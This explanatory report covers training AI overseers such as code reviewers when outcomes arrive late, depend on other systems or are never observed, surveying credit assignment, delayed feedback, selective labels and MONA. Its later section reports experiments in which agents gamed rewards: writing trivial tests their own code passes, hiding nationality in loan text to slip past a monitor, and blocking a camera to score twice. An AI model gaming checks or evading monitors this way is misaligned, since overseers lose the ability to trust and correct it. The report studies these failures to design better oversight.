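# Training AI overseers when outcomes are late, indirect and hard to attribute

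## What an AI overseer is and how it is trained

An AI overseer, or supervisory AI, is an AI system that judges, corrects or directs the work of other AI systems, called its workers. Its decision on a piece of their work (approve, reject or send back) is its verdict. Overseers are easiest to find in software, where AI produces more than people can read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day into its main codebase in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

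One reason to want overseers is the volume of work to check. Another is that the work may get too hard for a person to evaluate. Tallinn and Ngo argue in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that AIs acting on people's behalf will stay trustworthy only if somebody keeps monitoring and evaluating them. Researchers call the problem of evaluating such difficult work scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, which the trainer usually doesn't get to see.

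That is awkward, because training an overseer means telling it which of its verdicts were right.

### A code reviewer as the running example

An online shop might use AI agents to write most of its code. One agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that needs review before it merges into the shared code. The change alters how the product page loads, and its new lines would crash if the product did not exist. A second AI, the overseer, has to approve or reject the change now. It opens another file, finds a filter that screens out missing products before the new lines run, and approves the change.

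That part resembles a real case from the code review feature of GitHub's Copilot. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled missing products. This gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

The rest of this example is invented. Four months later, a third AI, tidying the codebase, deletes the filter because it looks redundant. The tests pass, since no test covers a missing product. Six weeks later, a supplier withdraws a product, and the page crashes for every customer who clicks on it. A fourth AI patches the page within the hour. Was the original approval a mistake?

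The crash is the outcome, meaning what finally happens after the verdict. The delay is the time or number of steps between the verdict and anything that could show whether it was right. Here it is more than five months, and it can be longer. While reviewing a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage product, Anthropic's review system found an older bug in the code next to it. The bug was a type mismatch that silently wiped the store of encryption keys on every sync. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives it as an example of something a human reading only the changed lines probably wouldn't look for. Whoever originally approved the faulty lines had presumably heard no complaint about them.

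Mediation means that the outcome depends on what other systems do after the verdict. In the case of the deleted filter, a later system turned harmless code into a fault. Later systems can also catch faults. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, Wang explains, a queue reruns the checks against the latest code before a change merges. The team then usually turns the change on only for employees at first, releases it to customers gradually, and can withdraw it quickly if something breaks. An overseer could therefore approve a bad change without any harm following.

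Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which decision, by which system, caused a result. The possible causes of the crash in the shop include the agent that wrote fragile lines, the overseer that passed them, the agent that deleted the filter, whatever approved the deletion, and everyone who failed to write a test. When something gets through at Anthropic, reviewers look for the layer of checks that should have caught it and examine the whole system rather than blaming a person, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's practice. But for the overseer to learn from the crash, somebody has to grade one particular approval from five months ago.

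### Judges, critics and orchestrators

The reviewer in the example is a judge, meaning it takes in a piece of work and returns a verdict. A judge that watches workers as they run and flags anything that looks wrong is usually called a monitor. Claude Approvals, one of the agents in Anthropic's Claude Ship, is a judge in real use. It works from a policy that the team writes and keeps in a file alongside the code, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). The policy can let it approve routine changes by itself and require a person's approval for others. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that, with the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a change can go from proposal to merged code without a person touching it.

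A critic writes feedback that a worker uses to revise its work. OpenAI trained one as part of its GPT-5-Codex model, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A critic affects the final code only through the worker, who may ignore a good comment or be clever enough that a vague one does no harm. In Claude Ship, the worker can be another AI, an agent called PR Steward that takes the review comments and edits the change.

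An orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to workers and combines their results. Anthropic's Code Review works this way internally. For each pull request, it dispatches a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, filter out false positives and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Bigger changes get more agents. The developer receives a single summary with comments on specific lines. An orchestrator's errors are probably the hardest to trace, because a badly divided task can look exactly like bad work by the workers.

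These roles can overlap. From the developer's point of view, Code Review is a critic. The two more thorough tiers of GitHub's Copilot reviewer add an AI that oversees the other AI reviewers by checking their findings.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Two training methods matter here. In supervised learning, the trainer gives the model many examples, each paired with the right answer, called a label. The model produces its own answer, and a procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. For the code reviewer, the examples would be thousands of past changes labeled "sound" or "faulty".

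Someone has to supply the marks used to train an overseer. One way is to wait and see what breaks. The Claude Code team collects changes that caused incidents or that it had to revert (undo), and engineers who know the code confirm what each bug was and where it was. The team tests its reviewer on this collection every day, according to @IT. Building a training set from late outcomes would require the same investigation for every example. Another way is to add the fault deliberately. Leike describes having a person insert a bug into a piece of code and write down what it was. Nobody needs to know how good the original code was, since the altered version is almost certainly worse. But the planted bugs have to resemble naturally occurring ones, which Leike concedes is difficult.

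Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it the right answers. The model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. The reviewer might read a code change, run some tests, deliver a verdict and get +1 or −1. The number can come from an automatic check, a person's rating, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate things. Tallinn and Ngo write that reward models are attractive because people can evaluate things they could never demonstrate, and they cite a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from people's evaluations. Training the reviewer this way depends heavily on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a person who could not review ten thousand lines of code could still tell a good review from a bad one.

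Labels and rewards are both training signals, and either can come from a proxy, an early, measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about. One tempting proxy is whether a code change was merged. Researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 pull requests written by AI agents. Their data include whether each one was merged, but not reverts, follow-up bug fixes or how the code held up over time, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). An overseer trained on records like these would learn to predict what gets accepted. Tallinn and Ngo describe a related danger, that the model itself may come to pursue a goal that tracks the reward through most of training and diverges from it afterwards.

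Developers also have to choose whether to reward the outcome or the steps the overseer takes. In the shop, an outcome-based reward would score the approval some months later, by whether the product page had crashed. A process-based reward would score the review itself, giving some credit for opening the second file, more for tracing how a missing product could reach the new lines, and none for a verdict based on the title of the change.

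Outcome-based rewards don't require a theory of good reviewing, and they can reinforce methods nobody had thought of. But they come late, and a single number has to cover every step the reviewer took. There are also outcomes nobody should wait for, such as Leike's example of whether an AI agent's actions harmed a person. Process-based rewards arrive the same day and apply to specific steps. But someone has to know which steps are good, and a model can learn to perform those steps just to look like a good reviewer.

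### The four results of a verdict

Set the timing aside for a moment and suppose that every change is simply sound or faulty. A verdict then has four possible results.

| | The change is sound | The change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer approves** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Overseer rejects** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. A false approval can crash a shop; a false alarm wastes a developer's afternoon and, if it happens often enough, teaches the developer to ignore the overseer. Trębacz and colleagues put this into a formula for deciding which findings a reviewer should post. It should favour those that maximise

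$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ is what it saves if so, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the damage a false alarm does. Some made-up numbers help. Say a real bug, caught now, saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth posting once the chance that it is correct passes about 21%. Now say the comment concerns a typo whose correction saves 2 minutes. It isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct. Silence scores zero in this sum, so a missed bug shows up only as a saving that the reviewer did not collect.

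How sensitive a checker should be depends on its job. When the same company uses automatic checks to train a model that writes code, it accepts an over-sensitive checker because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. A reviewer that developers work with should raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

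A false alarm may also have no observable outcome, because the rejected change never runs, whereas a false approval puts the code into use, where it may break.

### Good decisions that end badly

The table assumed that a change is permanently sound or faulty. The shop's change was sound when the overseer gave its verdict, and the code crashed only after another system removed the filter. The overseer had looked in the right place and drawn the right conclusion, but the result was still bad. In a shop where nobody ever deletes the filter, a second overseer might approve the same change after reading only its title, and the page would work for years. A trainer who judges overseers only by results would punish the first overseer and reward the second.

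Luck averages out over enough cases. Suppose 2% of the careful overseer's approvals end badly and 5% of the careless one's. After a hundred approvals each, the careless overseer will still look at least as good about one time in six, but after several thousand the gap is hard to miss. So rewarding overseers by outcome can work where outcomes are plentiful and quick. When outcomes take five months to arrive, a trainer may not have several thousand from an overseer that still resembles the current one. Averaging also removes only luck. If the staff who watch new releases always catch faults in the payment code and never in the product pages, careless approvals of payment code will look fine however many the trainer counts.

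The alternative is to reward the overseer's judgment, based on whether approval was the right decision given what it could have known at the time. This signal doesn't have to wait for the crash, and it doesn't punish bad luck. But it is hard to settle what the overseer could have known. Although it couldn't have known that the filter would be deleted, it could have considered that someone might delete an odd-looking filter in a codebase that AI agents tidy all day. A stricter reviewer would have held the change back until it came with a test for missing products. It is therefore unclear whether the approval was careful or only fairly careful, and people who know about the crash will be inclined to say the crash was foreseeable. The grader, whether a person or another AI, can also approve things wrongly. If it has the same blind spots as the overseer, nothing in the training will expose them,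 whereas a crash would.

So a trainer has to choose what the training signal should reward: the result, or the judgment given what was knowable at the time.

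## What theory says about late, shared and missing feedback

The drawbacks of rewarding an overseer for the result depend on whether that result comes late, has several causes or never appears. Researchers have studied all three cases, mostly before anyone trained AI overseers and mostly on games and toy problems.

### One reward for many decisions

Most reinforcement learning on results uses some version of the policy gradient. A policy is a model's rule for turning what it sees into a probability for each possible action. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, start from the simplest version. Without its discount on later rewards, it is

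$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\,\big(G_t - V(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers and $J$ for its average total reward. At step $t$ the model receives $x_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The term with the logarithm gives the direction to change $\theta$ to make that action more likely. $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards, and the baseline $V(x_t)$ is the expected value of that total before the action is chosen. Training therefore makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

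If the only reward is a single number at the end, the return $G_t$ is that same number at every step. Using $G_t$ gives an action credit for whatever happens after it, which Mesnard and colleagues call *post hoc ergo propter hoc* reasoning. The estimate is right on average but very noisy.

In a hypothetical project, an overseer gives 100 verdicts, each with an independent 50% chance of being right. Each right verdict adds one point to a final score, and the trainer sees only that score. One verdict changes the score by 1 point, while the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one verdict's effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the trainer needs about 390 projects in which the verdict was right and another 390 in which it was wrong. With 1,000 verdicts per project, the trainer needs ten times as many projects.

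Runs of that length are normal now. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a set-up in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task. If such a run fails, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

### Deciding while the results are still out

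An overseer also has to keep working while it waits for feedback. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much waiting increases a learner's regret when the learner chooses repeatedly from the same options and no choice affects the next. Regret is what the best single option would have earned minus what the learner earned. If the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose, researchers call the problem a bandit.

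In these results, the effect of delay depends on how many decisions are still awaiting feedback. If each result takes 150 days, an overseer that gives 100 verdicts a day has 15,000 outstanding, while one that gives a single verdict a day has 150, so the same delay is worse for the busier overseer.

If each option's payoffs keep the same distribution over time, delay adds to the regret:

$$\text{regret with delay} \;\le\; \text{regret without delay} + \sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i$$

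$\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best option, per decision, and $G_i$ is the largest number of choices of option $i$ awaiting feedback at once, on average. If the options are a quick review and a thorough one that is right 10 percentage points more often, the delay reduces the number of right verdicts by at most 0.1 × 15,000 = 1,500, however many years the overseer works.

If the payoffs can change in any way, which theorists call the adversarial case, delay multiplies the regret instead. The method that Joulani and colleagues analyse runs a separate copy of the learner for each outstanding decision, so that no copy decides again before it receives feedback on its last decision. With 15,000 decisions outstanding, the method needs 15,001 copies, each learning from a tiny share of the cases. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of decisions, as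 it typically does, the bound rises by a factor of √15,001, or about 122.

Overseers of AI workers are probably in between. Nobody picks their cases to defeat them unless a worker is trying to, but the payoffs can shift whenever developers replace a worker. These are also upper bounds, and for bandits, Joulani and colleagues had no proof that a better method was impossible.

### Moving the reward forward

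In code review, unlike in a bandit problem, a decision changes the situation for later decisions, so a learner needs to estimate what each action is eventually worth. It can wait for the end of each run and average the totals (the Monte Carlo method), but those totals include noise from everything that happened during the run. Or it can adjust each estimate towards the estimate one step later (temporal-difference learning), so that information about the final reward gradually spreads back through the steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that with delayed rewards, the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

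Their solution is to move the reward. A second network reads finished runs and learns to predict the final total at every step. The reward for a step is then the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

These rewards add up to the last prediction, and a final correction makes up any difference from the true total. Because every run keeps its total reward, the best policy stays the same even if the predictor is poor, though learning is faster with a good one.

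In the example of the shop with the deleted filter, a good predictor might put the chance that the product page keeps working at 90% before the review and 95% after the overseer opens the second file and approves the change. Four months later, another AI deletes the filter and the prediction drops to 40%. If each action is scored by how much it changes the prediction, the deletion is penalized 0.55 and the approval still earns 0.05.

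Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried RUDDER on three artificial tasks. In one, the player loses a little reward with each step towards a bomb and is rewarded for defusing it only at the end. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every rival method on all three tasks. They also added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and tested the combination on 52 Atari games. It learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and ended with higher scores on 29, with the clearest gains where rewards came late.

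Redistributing a delayed reward across earlier steps can introduce spurious rewards. For an overseer, the bigger obstacle is probably that the predictor used for redistribution learns only from finished runs. If outcomes take five months, the predictor won't be useful until many runs have finished, which is one reason to train on predicted or simulated outcomes instead.

### How shared causes raise the amount of data needed

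In these games, one player makes all the decisions. When the result also depends on other systems, it is surprisingly hard even to find out which of two overseers is better.

Suppose overseer A's verdicts are right 80% of the time and overseer B's are right 90% of the time. If someone checks the verdicts directly, it takes about 200 cases each to tell the overseers apart, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. If the trainer sees only whether each project succeeds, and a right verdict raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%, then A's projects succeed 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the time and B's succeed 68% of the time. Telling the overseers apart then takes about 8,700 cases each.

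The approximate formula for the number of cases is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates and 7.85 is the constant that goes with the 5% and the 80%. Most of the increase comes from the bottom of the fraction. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2, and squaring it multiplies the number of cases by 25. The rest comes from the top, because final success is closer to a coin flip than the correctness of a verdict is.

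At 100 verdicts a day, each overseer needs about three months to produce 8,700 cases, and the result of the last case arrives five months later. If a right verdict raised the chance of success only from 50% to 55%, the comparison would need about 156,000 cases per overseer. These numbers are for ranking two finished overseers, but training one requires many such comparisons between slightly different versions of its behaviour.

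### Dividing the credit

One old way to isolate a team member's contribution is to ask what the team would have achieved without it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the difference reward as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without that member. In practice the absent member usually has to do something, so *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces its action with a default:

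$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

$R(a)$ is the team's reward for what everyone actually did. In the second term, member $i$ takes the default action $c_i$ and everyone else's actions, $a_{-i}$, stay the same. Member $i$ cannot affect the second term, so anything it does that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward.

Suppose two workers each write a fix for the same fault, and an overseer checks the fixes and ships one. A checked fix is worth 10 to the shop, and an unchecked fix is worth 6 because it sometimes breaks something else. By default, a worker submits nothing and the overseer ships a fix without checking it. The overseer's difference reward is then 10 − 6 = 4. Each worker's is 10 − 10 = 0, because the other worker's fix would have done just as well, so training on these rewards would teach both workers that their work has no value.

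The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time, while those who haven't joined yet do the default. Each member gets the improvement that follows when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use this standard formula, written here for a team $N$ of $n$ members:

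$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{i\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

$Z$ is a group that has already joined, $f(Z)$ is what the group achieves, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before member $i$.

Three members can join in six orders. In two of them the overseer comes first and adds nothing, because there is no fix to check. In the other four it raises the value from 6 to 10. Its credit is the average over all six orders, 16/6, or about 2.67. Each worker adds 6 in the two orders where it comes first, and 10 in the one order where it comes right after the overseer and before the other worker. It adds nothing in the remaining three, so its credit is 22/6, or about 3.67. Shapley shares always add up to the full value, which here is the 10 that the fix is worth.

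The default makes a big difference, though. An overseer's default could just as reasonably be "reject everything", in which case nothing would ship without the overseer.

| | Difference reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer's default: ship unchecked** | | |
| Overseer | 4 | 2.67 |
| Each worker | 0 | 3.67 |
| **Overseer's default: reject everything** | | |
| Overseer | 10 | 6.67 |
| Each worker | 0 | 1.67 |

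The team did the same work in both halves of the table. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) cites the difficulty of choosing a default as one reason for a different approach, COMA. COMA compares a member's action with the average over what that member might have done under its current policy. For an overseer, that would mean comparing an approval with its usual mix of verdicts on similar changes. COMA also estimates the team's reward with a learned model, so it doesn't need a separate simulation for each member. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), COMA has been very influential, but few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better.

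Shapley credit also takes much more computation as teams grow, because it considers every possible group of members. A team of three has eight possible groups, and a team of twenty has more than a million. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling groups at random. Researchers have since adapted similar credit methods to teams of language models. With any of these methods, someone still has to find out, or guess, what would have happened if a member had acted differently.

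### Telling skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy gradient would make everything Alice did more likely, because her team won. The usual baseline doesn't help, since before the game Alice could only guess that her team had a 50% chance of winning.

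Their solution is to add hindsight to the baseline. They replace $V(x_t)$ with $V(x_t, \Phi_t)$, where $\Phi_t$ is information from later in the run, such as how good Megan was. With Megan on the team a win was nearly certain, so the win was no better than expected, and Alice rightly learns almost nothing from it.

The hindsight information must be independent of the action, given the situation at the time, as Megan's skill is independent of how Alice played. The estimate is then still right on average, and the comparison with the baseline is no noisier than before. If the information reveals the action, the baseline can account for the whole result, so that the model attributes everything to chance and nothing to the action. To prevent this, Mesnard and colleagues train a classifier to guess the action from the hindsight information, and penalise the information when it helps the classifier.

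The hindsight method was tested in a game with three rooms. In the first room, the player can pick up a key, which earns no immediate reward. The second room has ten apples, each worth either 1 or 10 points at random. In the third room, the key opens a door worth 1 point. The random variation in points from the apples is much larger than the reward for the door, and a standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. The hindsight method solved the game quickly and consistently.

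A similar baseline could reduce the 8,700 cases needed to compare A and B. If hindsight explained half of the variation in final success, about half as many cases would be enough.

An overseer's natural source of hindsight information is what other systems did after its verdict. Some of this is luck of Megan's kind, such as a supplier withdrawing a product. But people who release a change may check it more carefully if the overseer sounded unsure, and an AI that tidies the code may read the overseer's comments first. Their behaviour then depends on the verdict, so it fails the condition. Mesnard and colleagues give a corrected formula for this kind of mediation, where the verdict affects the outcome through what later systems do, but the formula no longer guarantees less noise.

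Another option is to replay the run. Li and colleagues treat each decision in a run as a member of a team. They replace some decisions with others that the same policy might have made, and keep the original random events wherever the replay still matches what happened. In one 100-step test, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. When the researchers added noise to every reward, the new method beat them all, including the hindsight method of Mesnard and colleagues.

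Li and colleagues also built a chain of up to 25 steps with a tempting shortcut at each one. Every older method failed by 15 steps. Their method lasted longer, but only if it also replayed the most informative parts of earlier runs more often. It also used more simulation in total. An overseer's trainer could replay a test suite this way, but not five months of customers clicking on a page.

Without replays, no amount of data will settle some cases. Zhang proves that a log of what a model saw, what it did and how things turned out may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an overseer might approve half of all changes and send back the other half, based on something the log doesn't record, and every case might end well. Approving is better on average if every change was safe to approve and sending back the approved ones would have done harm, perhaps because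 they closed a security hole. Sending back is better if it never does harm and the changes that were sent back would have crashed the site. The log would be the same either way. To find out which is true, the trainer would have to restore the exact situation before the verdict and try the opposite verdict.

### Outcomes that never appear

The shop never sees how a rejected change would have turned out, and *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes anyone sees, and the visible cases are not a random sample.

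Say 1,000 changes arrive, of which 100 are faulty, and two overseers review all of them.

| | Moderate overseer | Strict overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 850, of which 20 faulty | 700, of which 15 faulty |
| Rejected | 150, of which 70 sound | 300, of which 215 sound |
| Accuracy on approved changes | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on all changes | 91% | 77% |

A trainer who sees only the outcomes of approved changes will prefer the strict overseer, even though it is much worse. Training on those outcomes would push an overseer to reject more and more changes, and one that rejected nearly everything would have almost no recorded failures.

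Filling in the missing outcomes from approved changes that look similar can mislead, because the decision-maker may have seen something important that the records leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. When decision-makers differ in strictness, evaluators can compare a new overseer with them without filling anything in. They start with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker approved, whose outcomes are known. The new overseer rejects some of these until its total rejection rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, and the evaluators compare how many failures each lets through. This requires cases to reach the decision-makers more or less at random, and it provides no information about work that even the most lenient one rejected.

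*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses experts' agreement in place of missing labels where they consistently make the same decision. This assumes that the agreement comes from expertise, which is risky for AI overseers because several copies of one model will agree with each other whether or not they are right.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data used to evaluate a new system usually come from the decision process the system is meant to improve, and that high stakes make careful evaluation more necessary but also harder.

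Some outcomes are only missing for a while, and the length of the wait can depend on the verdict. When a bank's screening model flags a card payment as possible fraud, for example, an investigator can contact the cardholder and have an answer within days. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank may not find out until the cardholder notices it on a statement weeks later. An honest payment that goes through produces no report at all.

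Suppose that 200 payments in a week are fraudulent, the model flags half of them, and cardholders have reported 30 of the other 100 by the time the bank retrains the model. If the bank counts every unreported payment as honest, the new training data will include 70 frauds labeled honest, all of a kind the model already misses. The guarantee that delay only adds to regret doesn't cover this case, because Joulani and colleagues allow the delay to depend on the learner's decision but not on the outcome. Here the delay depends on both.

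The most dependable remedy is to audit a random sample of the rejected cases. The trainer finds out whether these cases were sound by letting them through or having an expert examine them. Because the sample is random, it represents the rest. If the trainer audits 5% of rejections, each audited case stands for 20 rejections.

Audits can be expensive. To estimate the share of the moderate overseer's rejections that are false alarms to within 10 percentage points either way, the trainer needs to audit about 96 of them. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 384. If auditing a change means putting it into use, about 51 of the first 96 will be faulty, and the shop's customers will encounter the faults. If each audit instead takes half an hour of an engineer's time, 96 audits take 48 hours, and the labels are the engineer's opinions, not outcomes. Running the rejected code in a test environment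 is cheaper and safer, but it won't show what happens when a supplier withdraws a product months later. A bank that audits its fraud screening by letting suspicious payments through loses money on the ones that are fraudulent.

Approved work also needs audits if its faults take months to appear, but faults are rare. Only 20 of the moderate overseer's 850 approvals are faulty, so an auditor would have to examine about 42 approvals, on average, to find a faulty one.

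### Grading the pieces

If feedback on the whole result is so hard to obtain, a trainer might prefer to grade small pieces as they are finished. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) analyses when that is enough. The learner has a high-level policy that sets goals, much as an orchestrator hands out tasks, and low-level policies that carry them out. The paper's example is a long essay, in which the high level chooses the arguments and the low level writes them up.

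They assume that a person can give reliable feedback only on short stretches of work. If an essay has 10 arguments of 200 words each, the person can judge a list of 10 arguments or a passage of 200 words, but not all 2,000 words at once. They also assume that someone has already specified the state the essay should be in after each goal is met, and that for every goal some low-level policy is certain to reach that state.

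A low-level policy could still write an excellent passage that leaves no good way to continue the essay. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the maximum reward for the whole task. No passage can then earn enough reward to make up for missing the goal. The bonus also lets the high level plan as if its goals will be met, even while the low-level policies are still learning.

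With numerical scores for the short pieces, the regret for the whole task is then at most roughly the sum of the pieces' regrets, plus a term that shrinks in relative terms as training goes on. This is encouraging for supervising long tasks, because lower-level errors add up rather than multiply and nobody has to grade a whole essay.

The result is weaker if people only say which of two pieces is better. Comparing two versions of the same argument doesn't show whether a different argument would have been better, so the trainer may also need people to compare whole outlines. They can judge each outline as if its arguments were written perfectly, which is easier, or as if the current low-level policies had written them. Assuming perfect writing biases the outline comparisons, so the trainer needs 16 times as many low-level comparisons to halve the part of the error that comes from low-level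 feedback. Four times as many are enough when people judge by what the current policies can do.

Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the learned policy is only as good as the goals. They leave open how to learn good goals and how people would keep track of what the low-level policies can currently do, though they suggest that AI might help with the tracking. They also assume that feedback on each short piece is reliable and prompt, and that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its pieces. These assumptions are just as hard for an overseer to meet. In the shop, the product page and the code cleanup were separate pieces of work, four months apart. Someone grading each as it was finished could reasonably have passed both.

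## Experiments that replace the late outcome with an earlier signal

A trainer who can't wait five months to learn whether an approval was right needs an earlier signal to base rewards on. Researchers have tried asking a grader to predict the consequences, simulating them, and reusing old situations whose results are already known. Another option is to train on work that is easy to check and hope the skill carries over. The main experiments trained workers, advisers and forecasters rather than overseers, so applying the results to overseers takes some extrapolation.

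### Judging by expected consequences

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, argues that rewards for long-term effects have to rely on prediction, because nobody can train an agent by letting it act, waiting 40 years and rewarding the result. A grader, either a person or an AI, has to predict what an action will lead to and judge how good that would be. The grader can let the action run first and look at its short-term effects.

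Such predictions are noisy, so Christiano suggests comparing actions directly instead of scoring each one. For example, it's easier for a grader to judge whether Alice is better off with a cup of coffee or without it than to estimate her happiness a year from now in each case and subtract, because the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the difference. In the shop, the grader would compare approving the change with sending it back, without forecasting the shop's total losses under each.

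He concedes that this limits the learner, whose judgment of long-term consequences depends on the grader's. If the grader never considers that another AI might delete the filter, the overseer gets no reward for considering it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Their concern was reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with a harmless-looking early step that sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each action only with

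$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is the grader's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the grader. For someone training an overseer, the attraction is that the whole reward is available without waiting for the outcome.

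### MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. In the two that involved language models, both methods used the same rewards. The difference was whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In one environment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests that its own code could easily pass. This agent earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

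In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow matched the recorded answer 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the later decision relied on such hints. The MONA agent got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

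The monitor probably contributed little to this result. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid them. So the loan test is good evidence for cutting off later rewards, but weak evidence about how good the grader's foresight has to be.

The last environment is a simple grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

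MONA had perfect foresight in that comparison because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved well. When they added noise, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a setting that worked without cheating. Heath replaced the perfect foresight with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference as the approval. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so, as Heath acknowledges, the agent may not have learned enough to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a learned grader is safe.

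### What the grader's foresight costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37" by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so a human grader would probably have discouraged it.

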